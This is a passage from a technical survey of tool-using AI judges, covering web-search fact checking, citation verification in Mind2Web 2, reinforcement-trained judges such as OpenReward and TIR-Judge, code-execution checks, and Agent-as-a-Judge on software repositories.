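Search helped most on recent facts, which the judges could not have learned in training. It made little difference on trivia, where the judges already did well without it. When Gemini judged the other two models' TriviaQA answers, agreement changed by one point in either direction, or about three questions.

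The stronger evidence comes from 1,800 answers to AmbigQA and HotpotQA questions that three graduate researchers also graded. On AmbigQA, three rounds of search raised GPT-4o mini's kappa from 0.38 to 0.91. Some of the gain over a text-only judge is possible without search. Taking the majority of ten verdicts from the text-only judge raised kappa to 0.52, and a vote among three different models reached 0.61, only slightly below one plain search. On HotpotQA, the three-model vote scored 0.53, one search 0.58 and three rounds 0.70.

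These results depend on the search engine. SAGE used Google results through Serper. With Tavily, another search service, kappa on the ambiguous questions fell to 0.70, although three rounds still did better than one. Two runs with Serper on separate days gave the same scores.

Some of TALE's evidence is weaker than it looks. On AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 81% of its own answers without search and 64% with it. Badshah and colleagues compare the 64% with the answers' average word overlap with the references, which was 63.4%. But two graders can accept the same share of answers and still disagree about which ones are correct.

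A verdict on the whole answer can also hide a false detail. Asked which of two tennis players was born first, a candidate model correctly answered Sherwood Stewart but gave his birth year as 1957 instead of 1946. SAGE found the error and still marked the answer as correct. A judge that split the answer into claims would have given it a lower precision score.

### Checking the pages that a report cites

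A research report usually cites its sources, so a judge can open those pages instead of running its own search. It then only has to decide whether each page supports the claim it is cited for. This can catch invented links, links to irrelevant pages and claims that misrepresent the cited page.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), from researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon, applies this check to 130 tasks that need long web searches. One task is to find five pieces of furniture that meet a set of requirements and fit a budget. Prices and stock change, so a stored answer would go out of date. The judge can instead check any answer against the requirements, which stay the same.

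Each task has its own judge, a Python script that uses the model o4-mini as an extractor and a verifier. The extractor copies names, prices and links from the answer. The verifier receives one claim, along with the text and a screenshot of the cited page, and decides whether the page supports it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted each script, and people corrected the drafts in two stages. The script fixes the checks in advance, so the judge is not strictly agentic.

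The checks form a tree with 50 nodes on average and 603 at most. Each check at the bottom returns 0 or 1, and the score of a node $v$ higher up depends on which of its children the script marks as critical:

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical child scores below 1} \\ \text{average of the non-critical children} & \text{if all critical children score 1} \\ 1 & \text{if all children are critical and score 1} \end{cases}$$

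In the furniture task, the budget is critical but the five items are not. An answer with four correct items scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't. All of the requirements for each item are critical, so the right wardrobe with a broken link scores 0.

To test the judges, a person repeated 720 of the bottom-level checks on 15 tasks and disagreed with the software on 35. A developer reviewed the disagreements with that person, and they concluded that the person had been wrong in 27. Of the other eight, one involved two cited pages that gave different years, three were mistakes by the verifier, and four occurred because the software had not opened a collapsed section of the page that contained the evidence. Counting the last seven as errors gives an accuracy of 99.0%.

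That figure may be somewhat too high, because nobody reviewed the 685 checks on which the person and the software agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of them. Even a small error rate matters in a long answer. A tree has 34 bottom-level checks on average, so if errors were independent, only about 72% of such answers would be scored without a wrong check. Many wrong checks would not change the final score, but one on a critical node could reduce it to zero.

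Labels for fact-checking are unreliable. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a judge for research reports that disagreed with the labels of an existing dataset, ExpertQA, on 90 of 200 claims. Fourteen of the 90 were hedges or general advice that arguably should have had no label. Experts then relabelled 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge on 28. A judge can therefore often disagree with a dataset and still be mostly right, although the experts did not recheck the claims on which the two agreed.

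### Training a judge to search

The judges above follow instructions about when and how to search. OpenReward, by Hu and colleagues, learned to do so by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that score well. Its reward for each attempt at comparing two long answers is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

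$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{EM}}$ is positive if the verdict matches the label, and $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{tool}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the choice of a suitable tool. The sign term is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong verdict gets no tool bonus. For each pair of answers, training compares several attempts and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. The reward doesn't directly measure whether the judge read the evidence correctly, so a lucky guess after a suitable search scores as high as a sound argument.

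The training set has about 27,000 pairs. On test pairs made in the same way, the trained judge scored between 90% on scientific topics and 93% on Wikipedia topics. Larger models that had not trained with the tools gained much less from them. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 58.3% to 63.2% on average, and DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 51.3% to 53.0%.

The medical results are a further reason to doubt these tests. Without tools, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the labelled answer in 33% of the 1,000 medical pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36%. A judge that only lacked medical knowledge would score about 50%, so these judges usually preferred the answers a model had written without a source document, perhaps because of their style or because some of them were better. OpenReward may have learned to recognise answers written from a document as well as to check facts.

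RRM-7B, the text-only judge that nearly matched the search-trained judge on outside benchmarks, was trained on 420,000 pairs. Training with search may therefore need less data, but the two judges differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### How search-based verdicts go wrong

Someone reviewing a wrong verdict needs a log of every claim that includes the original sentence, the rewritten claim, the search queries, the URL and date of each page, the passage the judge relied on, and the label.

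#### Bad claim splitting

Liu and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 facts extracted by SAFE's method. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those were missing a condition. One answer included the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for jewellery disappeared. The extracted fact left out the "if" clause, so the search tested a prediction that was not in the answer. SAFE also left out some links between facts, such as one event causing another.

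Splitting an answer too finely distorts the score in another way. From a passage about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum and that it is one of the best such museums. If a judge added "Marrow Point has a lighthouse" and "1871 is a year" to the earlier example, the score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 even though the answer had not changed.

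In a log, these faults show up as claims that lack an "if" or "because" from the original sentence, or as groups of claims that differ by only a few words. Liu and colleagues used three models to find incomplete and missing facts, and a model to repair them. No single model agreed well with the human annotators, but together the three flagged 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. Flagging a complete fact by mistake did little harm, because a model can rewrite it without making it wrong. Merging near-duplicate claims before scoring deals with the repetition.

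#### Weak and circular sources

When many pages copy the same mistake, it looks strongly supported. SAGE relies on agreement between sources and does not measure their credibility, so it cannot discount such a claim. VeriScore searches for the claim word for word, which may make the problem worse because such a query favours pages that repeat the claim. The signs in a log are several passages with nearly the same wording, or pages that all refer back to one source, possibly the page the candidate copied from.

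A judge can count copies as one source, look for the original document and write its first query from the question, as SAGE does. It also needs a rule for sources that conflict. When one cited page gave 2016 and another 2017, *Mind2Web 2* accepted the claim because one supporting page was enough. VeriScore would have labelled it unresolved. Neither rule establishes which year is right. The judge needs other defences against pages planted to mislead it.

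#### Changed pages

Reference answers can go out of date. For example, the right answer to "Where is EMNLP this year?" changes because EMNLP, a language-technology conference, was in Suzhou in 2025 and is in Hungary in 2026. SAGE's FreshQA reference answers date from December 2024 but its searches date from 2025, so a judge that found a newer fact could be marked wrong.

If a claim's label changes between two runs with the same claim and query, the pages or the search results have probably changed. Saving the pages solves this for repeated tests, which is why Liu and colleagues published theirs in full. But saved pages can't confirm a claim about something that happened after the judge saved them. According to *HalluLens*, live search suits testing whether an answer is true now, while fixed sources suit testing whether a model departs from what it learned in training.

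#### Finding the benchmark's own answer

The questions and answers in AmbigQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA are public, so a judge that searches the open web during a test may find a copy of the dataset. It will then look more accurate than it would on new questions. The search log would show a dataset host among the addresses, or a passage that contains the test question word for word. Developers can block those sites, have the judge search a set of saved pages that excludes them, or repeat the verdict without the suspect result. *Mind2Web 2* keeps the scoring scripts for 120 of its 130 tasks private, mainly so that nobody trains a model on them, and this also keeps the scripts out of search results.

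#### Absence of evidence read as falsity

Song and colleagues asked people to label 320 claims using only the search results. The results supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 unresolved. Some of the unresolved claims were too vague to check, and for others no page mentioned the decisive detail. Because so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore labels both contradicted and unresolved claims "unsupported". A low score may therefore mean that the search found little, rather than that the answer was false. In the lighthouse example, leaving the unresolved claim out of the count would raise the score from 0.67 to 0.75.

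SAGE has to answer true or false, which causes the same problem. One candidate answer stated that the actor Donnie Yen had won a wushu tournament several times. The search found nothing about tournaments, so SAGE rejected the answer, although human graders had accepted it. SAGE's instructions also let it use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive, which can cause the opposite mistake. It once accepted, without any evidence, that Sarah Michelle Gellar had starred in the television show *Roseanne*. Badshah and colleagues studied 100 of SAGE's disagreements with human graders and attributed 15 to incomplete evidence and 13 to invented support of this kind.

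A judge has mistaken a lack of evidence for disproof if it labels a claim false but its log contains no passage that contradicts the claim. It can instead search again in different words, report unresolved claims separately, and abstain if those claims would decide the verdict. When checking citations, however, *Mind2Web 2* treats a claim as unsupported if the cited page won't open, which is reasonable because a reader who followed the link couldn't confirm the claim either.

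## Checking answers by running code, and training a judge to do it

A web search can show when a lighthouse opened, but not whether a program works or how often a letter appears in a reply. To check things like these, a judge can write a short program, run it and read the output. Judges use code this way to check whether a reply meets a requirement the user stated, to redo a calculation in an answer, or to test a program the candidate wrote.

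### Measuring a stated requirement

Xu and colleagues trained a judge called TIR-Judge (for "tool-integrated reasoning") to use a Python interpreter. In one of their examples, a user asks for a letter to a friend who has moved away. It must be in English, entirely in capitals, and contain at least 40 O's. Reply A meets all these requirements. Reply B starts well but ends in garbled text that includes lower-case words such as "remember".

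TIR-Judge writes a few lines of Python that count the capital Os in each reply and check whether the reply is all in capitals by comparing it with an uppercase copy. Qwen3-8B, a text-only judge, counts the Os in the same replies sentence by sentence and adds them up.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge: number of Os | 58 | 60 | |
| TIR-Judge: all in capitals? | yes | no | A |
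| Text-only judge: number of Os | 23 | 20 | |
| Text-only judge: all in capitals? | yes | yes | B |

The text-only judge miscounts both replies, marks both as failing, and misses the lower-case words. It then picks B for having more Os, although it counted 20 in B and 23 in A. TIR-Judge gets the verdict right with only two exact measurements. Its script doesn't check whether the replies are in English or make sense, so it would have missed the garbled text if that had also been in capitals.

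Peng and colleagues turned this kind of check into a fixed procedure. A model extracts the exact requirements from the instruction, such as length, format or keywords. It then writes a Python script that returns 1 for each requirement the reply meets and 0 for each it doesn't. If the script crashes, the model rewrites it using the error message. The reply's score is the average of these values.

IFBench, built to test the procedure, contains 444 pairs of replies by GPT-4o. One reply in each pair meets every requirement and the other breaks at least one. With GPT-4o mini writing the scripts, the full system chose the right reply 75.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% when a single overall score from the model replaced the scripts. The system's advantage over GPT-4o mini alone was largest on the 264 pairs in which the worse reply broke only one requirement (78.0% compared with 51.9%).

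The repair step catches only scripts that crash, not scripts that run but measure the wrong thing. In one of Xu and colleagues' failure cases, a user asks how to learn AI from online courses. The reply must have exactly 150 words, use "AI" at least three times, and be a numbered list in which each item begins with a capital letter and ends with a full stop. The candidate reply has seven numbered items, each with its opening words in bold.

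TIR-Judge's script looks for list items by searching for a number followed by a full stop, a space and a capital letter. In the raw text, two asterisks marking bold type stand between the space and the capital, so the script finds no list items and the judge gives the reply 1 out of 10.

The reply did have faults. The script counted 147 words, and the last item ended with an exclamation mark. But a score of 1 is too harsh here, since the judge's instructions define it as a reply that is irrelevant, evasive or fails on key points. The same script counts "AI" by searching for the letters "ai" anywhere in the text, regardless of case. Its count of nine was correct, but it would also have counted the "ai" in "training" or "email".

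The script counted zero items in a reply that clearly contained seven numbered ones, and it produced no error message. Xu and colleagues point out that counting the items by reading would have been simpler and more reliable. When a script returns a surprising zero, the judge should look at the text again before it scores. They also found scripts that used undefined variables, and one case in which a judge checking for a keyword treated the curly brackets around it as part of the word.

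### Recomputing a calculation

Judges can also rerun the arithmetic in a mathematical answer, but correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose a candidate solves $\sqrt{x+6} = x$ by squaring both sides to get $x^2 - x - 6 = 0$, and gives both solutions of the quadratic, 3 and −2. A script that checks them against the quadratic will confirm both. To catch the error, the script has to substitute them into the original equation, where −2 fails because $\sqrt{4}$ is 2, not −2.

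In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that checks mathematical solutions in both directions. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the one before. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it satisfies every condition in the problem, which would catch the −2. In each check, the judge lists the steps to examine, goes through them one at a time, using Python where it helps, and then decides whether the solution is correct. The system combines the two results.

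The system scores a solution by the probability that the judge assigns to the word "True" in its verdict. Unlike a plain yes or no, this score can rank many solutions to one problem. Zhang and colleagues used it for best-of-N selection, and the table shows how often the chosen solution was correct with 128 solutions per problem.

| Judge | MATH500 | GSM8K (school problems) | AIME 2024 (competition) |
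|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way judge with Python, 4 billion parameters | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning in text | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Reward model that scores each step, 7 billion | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Reward model that scores the whole answer, 70 billion | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gap between their small judge and much larger reward models. Qwen3-4B is a more informative comparison because their judge started from that model. On MATH500, the gap between those two is smaller, at 6.6 points. They differ in training, two-way checking and the use of Python, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Python. On AIME, the judge's lead over the step-by-step reward model is two problems out of only 30.

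### Testing a submitted program

When the answer being judged is a program, the judge can run it on test inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Findeis and colleagues found that this helped on competition code in experiments where the interpreter could write its own tests. But someone has to work out the correct outputs, and a judge that writes its own tests can get those outputs wrong.

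Suppose a task asks for the median of a list of numbers. If the list has an even length, the median is the average of the two middle numbers. A candidate's program sorts the list and returns the middle number, or the higher of the two middle numbers if the length is even. The table shows how this faulty program and a correct one would do on three possible tests.

| Test | Faulty program | Correct program |
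|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 should give 2 | passes | passes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 2.5 | fails | passes |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 should give 3 | passes | fails |

The test with three numbers is correct, but passing it shows only that the program handles that list, and gives no evidence about lists of even length. The test that expects 3 is worse than no test, because it accepts the faulty program and rejects the correct one. The test code would still run without errors and log a clear result. A judge could easily write such a test if it misread the task the same way the candidate did.

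In pairwise judging, a judge can reduce this risk by running both programs on many inputs and examining only those where their outputs differ. It then has to work out only a few correct outputs, so it can take more care over each. This won't reveal a fault that both programs share, but such a fault doesn't affect which one is better.

Generated tests therefore need to be measured both on whether they are correct and on whether they can tell good programs from bad ones. *RLAnything* (2026) measures both when it trains a model to write tests. It treats a program as correct if it passes all the tests that came with the dataset, and a new test as correct if every such program passes it. It then measures how accurately the new tests identify correct and incorrect programs. The three-number median test would do well on the first measurement and badly on the second. Both the tests and the programs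 improved when the system trained them together.

These labels depend on the original tests. If those tests miss a fault, a faulty program counts as correct, and a new test that exposes the fault counts as wrong. Training could then discourage the tests a judge most needs.

A pass or fail result may also give too little information for training a model to write code. *CodeScaler* (2026) instead trained coding models with a learned reward model, and reports consistent gains over rewards based on test results. It attributes these gains to the learned score's finer distinctions between programs. The reward model was trained on preference pairs based on verified coding problems, so correctness checks still contributed at an earlier stage.

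### Themis and learning by imitation

Peng and colleagues built their procedure around existing models without training them to use tools. Li and colleagues had already trained Themis to use tools by having it copy examples, in 2023.

Li and colleagues gave Themis seven tools, including a calculator, a code interpreter and a translator. They collected 13,604 training questions, each with a good answer and a bad one. GPT-4 decided which tool to call and wrote the call, people ran it and recorded the result, and GPT-4 then wrote a rationale. Li and colleagues removed examples that had an invalid format, lacked a relevant call or took more than three steps. Themis learned from the rest by minimising

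$$L = L_{\mathrm{rank}} + \alpha \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( L_{\mathrm{tool}}(t) + \beta L_{\mathrm{obs}}(t) \right) + \omega L_{\mathrm{rat}} \right)$$

The term $L_{\mathrm{rank}}$ falls as the good answer's score rises above the bad one's. The other terms fall as the model gets better at reproducing the $T$ tool calls, the tool results and the rationale. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and used $\beta$ and $\omega$ to switch terms on or off.

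Tools raised accuracy on questions about code from 88.4% to 99.5%. The gain on calculator questions was smaller, from 94.2% to 98.1%, because the reward model was already nearly always right without tools. The rationale mattered most on questions that needed several tools, where removing it lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 68.7%.

Li and colleagues altered some of the tool results to test whether Themis used them. For a question about the weather in New York, they changed the recorded weather from sunny to raining, which made the previously correct answer wrong. Accuracy fell only slightly on these altered examples, so Themis was probably using the results and not just recognising good answers.

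Themis's average accuracy was also 2.4 points lower when training left out $L_{\mathrm{obs}}$, a term that rewards the model for predicting what a tool will return. This is odd, because a judge has no need to predict a result that the tool is about to supply. TIR-Judge and AgentV-RL instead mask the tool output during training, so the judge can read it but isn't trained to reproduce it. Their developers worried that a judge would otherwise memorise outputs.

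Themis may have benefited from memorising, because its test questions came from the same process as its training questions. On 150 questions from another dataset, the version without $L_{\mathrm{obs}}$ scored slightly higher, 71.7% against 70.0% after further training, but the difference is too small to be conclusive.

A more basic limit of learning by imitation is that training rewards Themis for choosing the same tools GPT-4 chose in the examples, whether or not those choices improve the verdict.

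### How TIR-Judge learned to run code

Xu and colleagues, who published their work in October 2025, instead trained TIR-Judge with reinforcement learning, so it could try its own checks and learn from the verdicts they led to. The main version, TIR-Judge-Zero, started from Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters and learned without examples from a stronger model.

The training set has 26,361 examples. In nearly all of them, the judge scores replies one at a time or picks the better of two. In 1,461, it picks the best from a longer list.

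| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,036 |
| Code | 6,472 |
| General helpfulness | 4,000 |
| Other reasoning | 3,590 |
| Exact instructions | 3,263 |
| Safety | 1,000 |

People supplied some of the preferences. For many of the others, open models responded to questions with known solutions or to instructions that software can check, and software then separated the right responses from the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues kept only the helpfulness pairs with a clear winner and removed examples that overlapped with the tests they planned to use.

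During an attempt, the judge alternates between reasoning and code. The harness (the software around the model) runs each piece of code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and adds the output to the record. If the code fails, the judge sees only the last line of the error message. It can make up to three tool calls without losing reward. The reward for the whole attempt is

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times I)$$

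$R_c$ is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When the judge scores replies separately, the verdict is correct if the better reply gets the higher score. $I$ is 1 if both the format and tool conditions hold, and 0 otherwise. The format condition requires the judge to mark its code and verdict in a set way. On safety and general helpfulness examples, the format condition also requires the judge to use no tools. The tool condition requires the judge's code to run without errors and limits the judge to three tool calls.

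| Attempt | $R_c$ | $I$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, clean code | 1 | 1 | 1 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 1 |
| Correct verdict, code that failed | 1 | 0 | 1 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.1 |
| Correct verdict on a safety question, with a tool call | 1 | 0 | 1 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.1 |
| Wrong verdict, clean code | 0 | 1 | 0 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0 |

Because the formula multiplies the two parts, tidy code gets no reward if the verdict is wrong. When Xu and colleagues added the rewards instead, the 4-billion-parameter judge's average score on a group of tests called PPE Correctness fell from 76.3% to 71.6%. As with OpenReward, a judge still gets the full reward if it reaches the right verdict by luck, in this case through a faulty script.

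For each example, the judge makes eight attempts. Training then compares the reward $R_i$ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The effect of a 0.1 reward, given for a correct verdict with failed code, therefore depends on the other attempts. If the other seven verdicts are all wrong, the average is about 0.01, and training encourages the attempt. If two others are correct with working code and five are wrong, the average is about 0.26, and training discourages it. So a judge that is usually wrong first learns to reach the right verdict, and a better judge learns to do so with working code. Training skips examples on which all eight verdicts are right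 or all are wrong.

Reinforcement learning is one part of a longer cycle:

1. Xu and colleagues train the original model with reinforcement learning.
2. The trained judge makes four new attempts at each example. They keep only correct verdicts with valid format and error-free code.
3. If several attempts at an example remain, they select the one with the fewest tool calls, and the shortest if there is a tie.
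4. They fine-tune the original model on the selected attempts, so that it learns to imitate them.
5. They train the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning again. They keep the version that does best on examples set aside for this purpose, and can then repeat the cycle.

Selection favours short attempts, which helps to keep the finished judge fast. Selection and fine-tuning without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains.

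A second version, TIR-Judge-Distill, is trained first to imitate about 10,000 successful attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with reinforcement learning. At 8 billion parameters, it took 11 hours to train on eight H100 processors and cost about $340, compared with 29 hours and $690 for TIR-Judge-Zero. TIR-Judge-Distill scored lower than TIR-Judge-Zero on PPE Correctness (73.0% to 75.7%) but higher on IFBench (74.3% to 68.9%).

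Zhang and colleagues trained their mathematical judge in a similar way but with a simpler reward, +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They first trained it to imitate 15,000 selected checks, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples. They trained the same model to do both the forward and the backward check. The reward doesn't directly encourage working code or few tool calls, so code that fails lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong verdict.

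### What training changed

The table compares the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero with its starting model, Qwen3-8B, at choosing the better of two replies. PPE Correctness is the average of the five tests below it.

| Test | No tools | Python, no training | Python and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PPE Correctness** | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Short programs | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
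| Exact instructions | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| General knowledge | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| **IFBench** | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |

Giving Qwen3-8B a code interpreter without any additional training hardly changed its average on PPE Correctness. It got better at judging mathematics and worse at judging short programs. Its IFBench score fell by almost nine points, even though code can check many of that test's requirements. After training, the largest gains came on exact instructions, mathematics and short programs, where a script can often determine whether an answer is correct. On graduate-level science, the trained judge was barely better than the original model without tools.

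Untrained tool use lowered accuracy even more when the judge scored replies separately, from 55.9% to 27.1% on IFBench. A judge that gave every reply the same score would have got 50%, because a tie counts as half correct.

Broken code explains little of this. Xu and colleagues reported syntax error rates of 5.0% for the untrained judge and 1.2% for TIR-Judge-Zero, and formatting error rates of 1% or less for both. They reported no runtime errors, which is hard to reconcile with the undefined variables among their failure cases. Still, most of the untrained judge's scripts evidently ran. More often, the scripts seem to have measured the wrong thing or the judge seems to have misused the result.

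A stronger model gained more from tools it hadn't been trained to use. With an interpreter, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on PPE Correctness, and from 75.0% to 84.0% on that test's exact-instruction questions. But it fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on RewardBench, a general test. Xu and colleagues attribute declines like this to a limit on tool calls, because the model sometimes made too many and didn't finish properly. Untrained tool use therefore gives poor results partly because small models are weak, and a developer with a strong model should measure how much tools help without training before paying for it.

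A fixed procedure may also make training unnecessary. Xu and colleagues ran Peng and colleagues' system on the same Qwen3-8B model, and it scored 67.0% on IFBench, close to TIR-Judge-Zero's 68.9%. Part of that score came from the system's separate reward model, which scores 62.9% alone. On PPE Correctness, the system scored only 65.6%, no better than the plain model. It uses code only to check exact requirements, whereas TIR-Judge can also use code to check calculations and programs.

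Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the replies. When Xu and colleagues swapped the two replies, the RM-Bench accuracy of the untrained 4-billion-parameter judge with tools fell from 75.7% to 66.9%. The accuracy of the trained judge of the same size changed by only 0.2 points. The trained 8-billion-parameter judge was about equally accurate whether the better reply was longer or shorter.

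### Separating the tool from the training

The rise from 65.7% to 75.7% doesn't show how much the interpreter contributed, because training on about 26,000 examples might have improved the judge's verdicts without any tool. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second judge on the same data in the same way, but with code execution switched off.

After one round of reinforcement learning, the judge with tools was consistently more accurate than the text-only judge on reasoning and exact instructions, but slightly less accurate on chat and safety. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper that the tool itself helps, since the two judges differ in little else. It also suggests that learning to use the tool makes a judge slightly less accurate on questions that don't need it, even though the reward discouraged tool calls on safety and helpfulness examples.

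Judges trained on only one kind of task did poorly on others. Those trained only on chat or only on reasoning questions had few chances to practise with the interpreter, so they never learned to use it well.

Running code did little for factual questions. On *RewardBench 2*, TIR-Judge-Zero with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1% on mathematics, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 74.9%. On factual questions it scored 64.8%, far behind Claude Opus 4 at 82.7% and GPT-4.1 at 82.9%. A script can compare the year in a reply with the correct year, but the judge has to supply the correct year from its training. Larger models tend to retain more facts, so a small judge would need search or a reference answer to make up the difference.

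### Putting the verdicts to use

Higher accuracy on test pairs matters only if it leads to better answers or better models. Xu and colleagues tried TIR-Judge on best-of-N selection, choosing among 16 solutions to each problem from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The judge compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament. The table shows how many of the 30 problems each method solved.

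| Model that wrote the solutions | One solution | Majority vote of 16 | Chosen by TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Qwen3 32B, with extended reasoning | 22 | 24 | 24 |

With the weaker model, right answers were often in the minority, so a vote rejected them. The judge could still find them, perhaps partly by solving the problems itself in Python. With the stronger model, the most common answer was usually right, and the judge did not improve on voting. On the 2024 problems, voting beat the judge by 26 to 25 for this model. The judge was more useful for programs, where voting works less well. It raised the number of BigCodeBench tasks solved by DeepSeek-Coder's programs from 285 to 448 out of 1,139, while a majority vote raised it to 328.

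Peng and colleagues used their system to prepare training data. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote eight replies to each instruction, and the system picked the best and the worst. They then trained Zephyr to prefer the better ones. The resulting model scored 58.2% on a test of following exact instructions and 55.3% on trivia questions. When an ordinary reward model picked the replies instead, the scores were 52.7% and 51.6%.

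Training on a judge's verdicts can also pass on the judge's biases. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two reward models for training a 9-billion-parameter model to write applications. One reads the code, and the other only uses the running application. Each trained model scored higher on its own reward model, so those scores can't show which method is better. More neutral measures favoured the reward model that used the application. The model trained on its scores produced more applications that built successfully, and wrote 35.7% less code. Reward models that read code are known to favour longer programs, whereas a judge that only uses the application can't see how long the code is.

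## Inspecting repositories and testing running software

A judge can test a short program in isolation, but a coding agent often produces a project with many files, and the code for one requirement may be spread across several of them. The judge has to find those files first, then check that the parts work together, because a correct function has no effect if the program never calls it.

### One requirement from start to finish

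Suppose a user asks an agent to analyse the records of a bicycle-hire scheme. One requirement is that running `report.py` should save the average length of a ride in each month to `monthly.csv`, leaving out cancelled rides. The agent leaves these invented files:

```
README.md
data/rides.csv
src/clean.py
src/report.py
src/old_report.py
results/monthly.csv
```

1. The judge maps the project by listing the files and noting which ones use each other. `report.py` imports `clean.py`, and nothing imports `old_report.py`.
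2. It picks out the files that bear on the requirement: `report.py`, `clean.py`, the ride data and the saved result.
3. It reads them. `clean.py` contains a function called `drop_cancelled`, which removes cancelled rides correctly, but `report.py` never calls it.
4. It copies the project into a sandbox, deletes the old `monthly.csv` so that it can't mistake it for a new one, and runs `report.py`. The data has four rides for January, which lasted 10, 20, 30 and 0 minutes. The last is a cancelled ride. The new file gives an average of 15 minutes, but the average without the cancelled ride is 20.
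5. It records the verdict "not met", along with the missing call in `report.py`, the command it ran and the two averages.

A judge that read only `clean.py` would have accepted the work, and one that only ran the program would have found the wrong average but not its cause. Many judges skip the fourth step because a large project can be hard to set up. They instead read the output from the agent's own run, which may come from an earlier version of the code.

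### Agent-as-a-Judge and its benchmark

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues built a judge that works through a project in much this way (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, October 2024; ICML 2025). They tested it on DevAI, a benchmark they made for the purpose, which has 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to build a program that recognises emotions in speech, and its requirements include loading a particular dataset in one named file and saving the program's accuracy to another. Many requirements depend on earlier ones, since a program can't report its accuracy before it has a model.

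Three open-source coding systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. All three ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and had 30 minutes per task.

To make the reference labels, three AI experts first marked every requirement independently, with few instructions. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. Some disagreements came from mistakes, and others from different rules for judging. For example, GPT-Pilot often used dummy data in place of the real dataset. One expert rejected this. Another judged each step as if a minimal version of any failed earlier step existed, so a failure to load the real data didn't automatically count against later steps. One expert ran no code, while another accepted code only if it ran and met the requirement.

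The three then discussed their differences until they agreed on every requirement. As a check, ten other experts marked seven of the tasks, and their majority verdict matched the consensus about 95% of the time.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the consensus. The second row, calculated from the first, is the score a judge would get by rejecting everything.

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
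|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met, according to the consensus | 22.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% |
| Rejecting every requirement | 77.9% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Text-only judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Text-only judge, with trajectories | 68.9% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, with trajectories | 92.1% | 86.6% | 90.2% |
| One expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
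| Majority of the three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

On OpenHands, the text-only judge without trajectories accepted only 11.5% of the requirements, about a quarter as many as the experts did, and performed little better than a judge that rejects everything. With trajectories, it performed worse on MetaGPT than a judge that rejects everything. Agent-as-a-Judge matched or beat the average expert in most cases, at about 2% of the cost of the human review. The comparison slightly favours the experts because they wrote the consensus.

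These figures are dated because they come from weak coding systems. None completed more than one of the 55 tasks, and their projects ran to a few hundred lines at most. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) also argues that DevAI mostly checks whether programs run and produce output in the right format, and that it shows little about the quality of the engineering.

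### What each module contributed

Zhuge and colleagues designed eight modules and added them one at a time, using the OpenHands projects to measure the effect.

| Module added | What it does | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | decides whether the evidence meets the requirement | 65.0% |
| Graph | maps the files and their dependencies | 76.0% |
| Read | opens files in 33 formats, including images and video | 82.2% |
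| Locate | picks the files that a requirement refers to | 90.4% |
| Search | finds related pieces of code | 86.1% |
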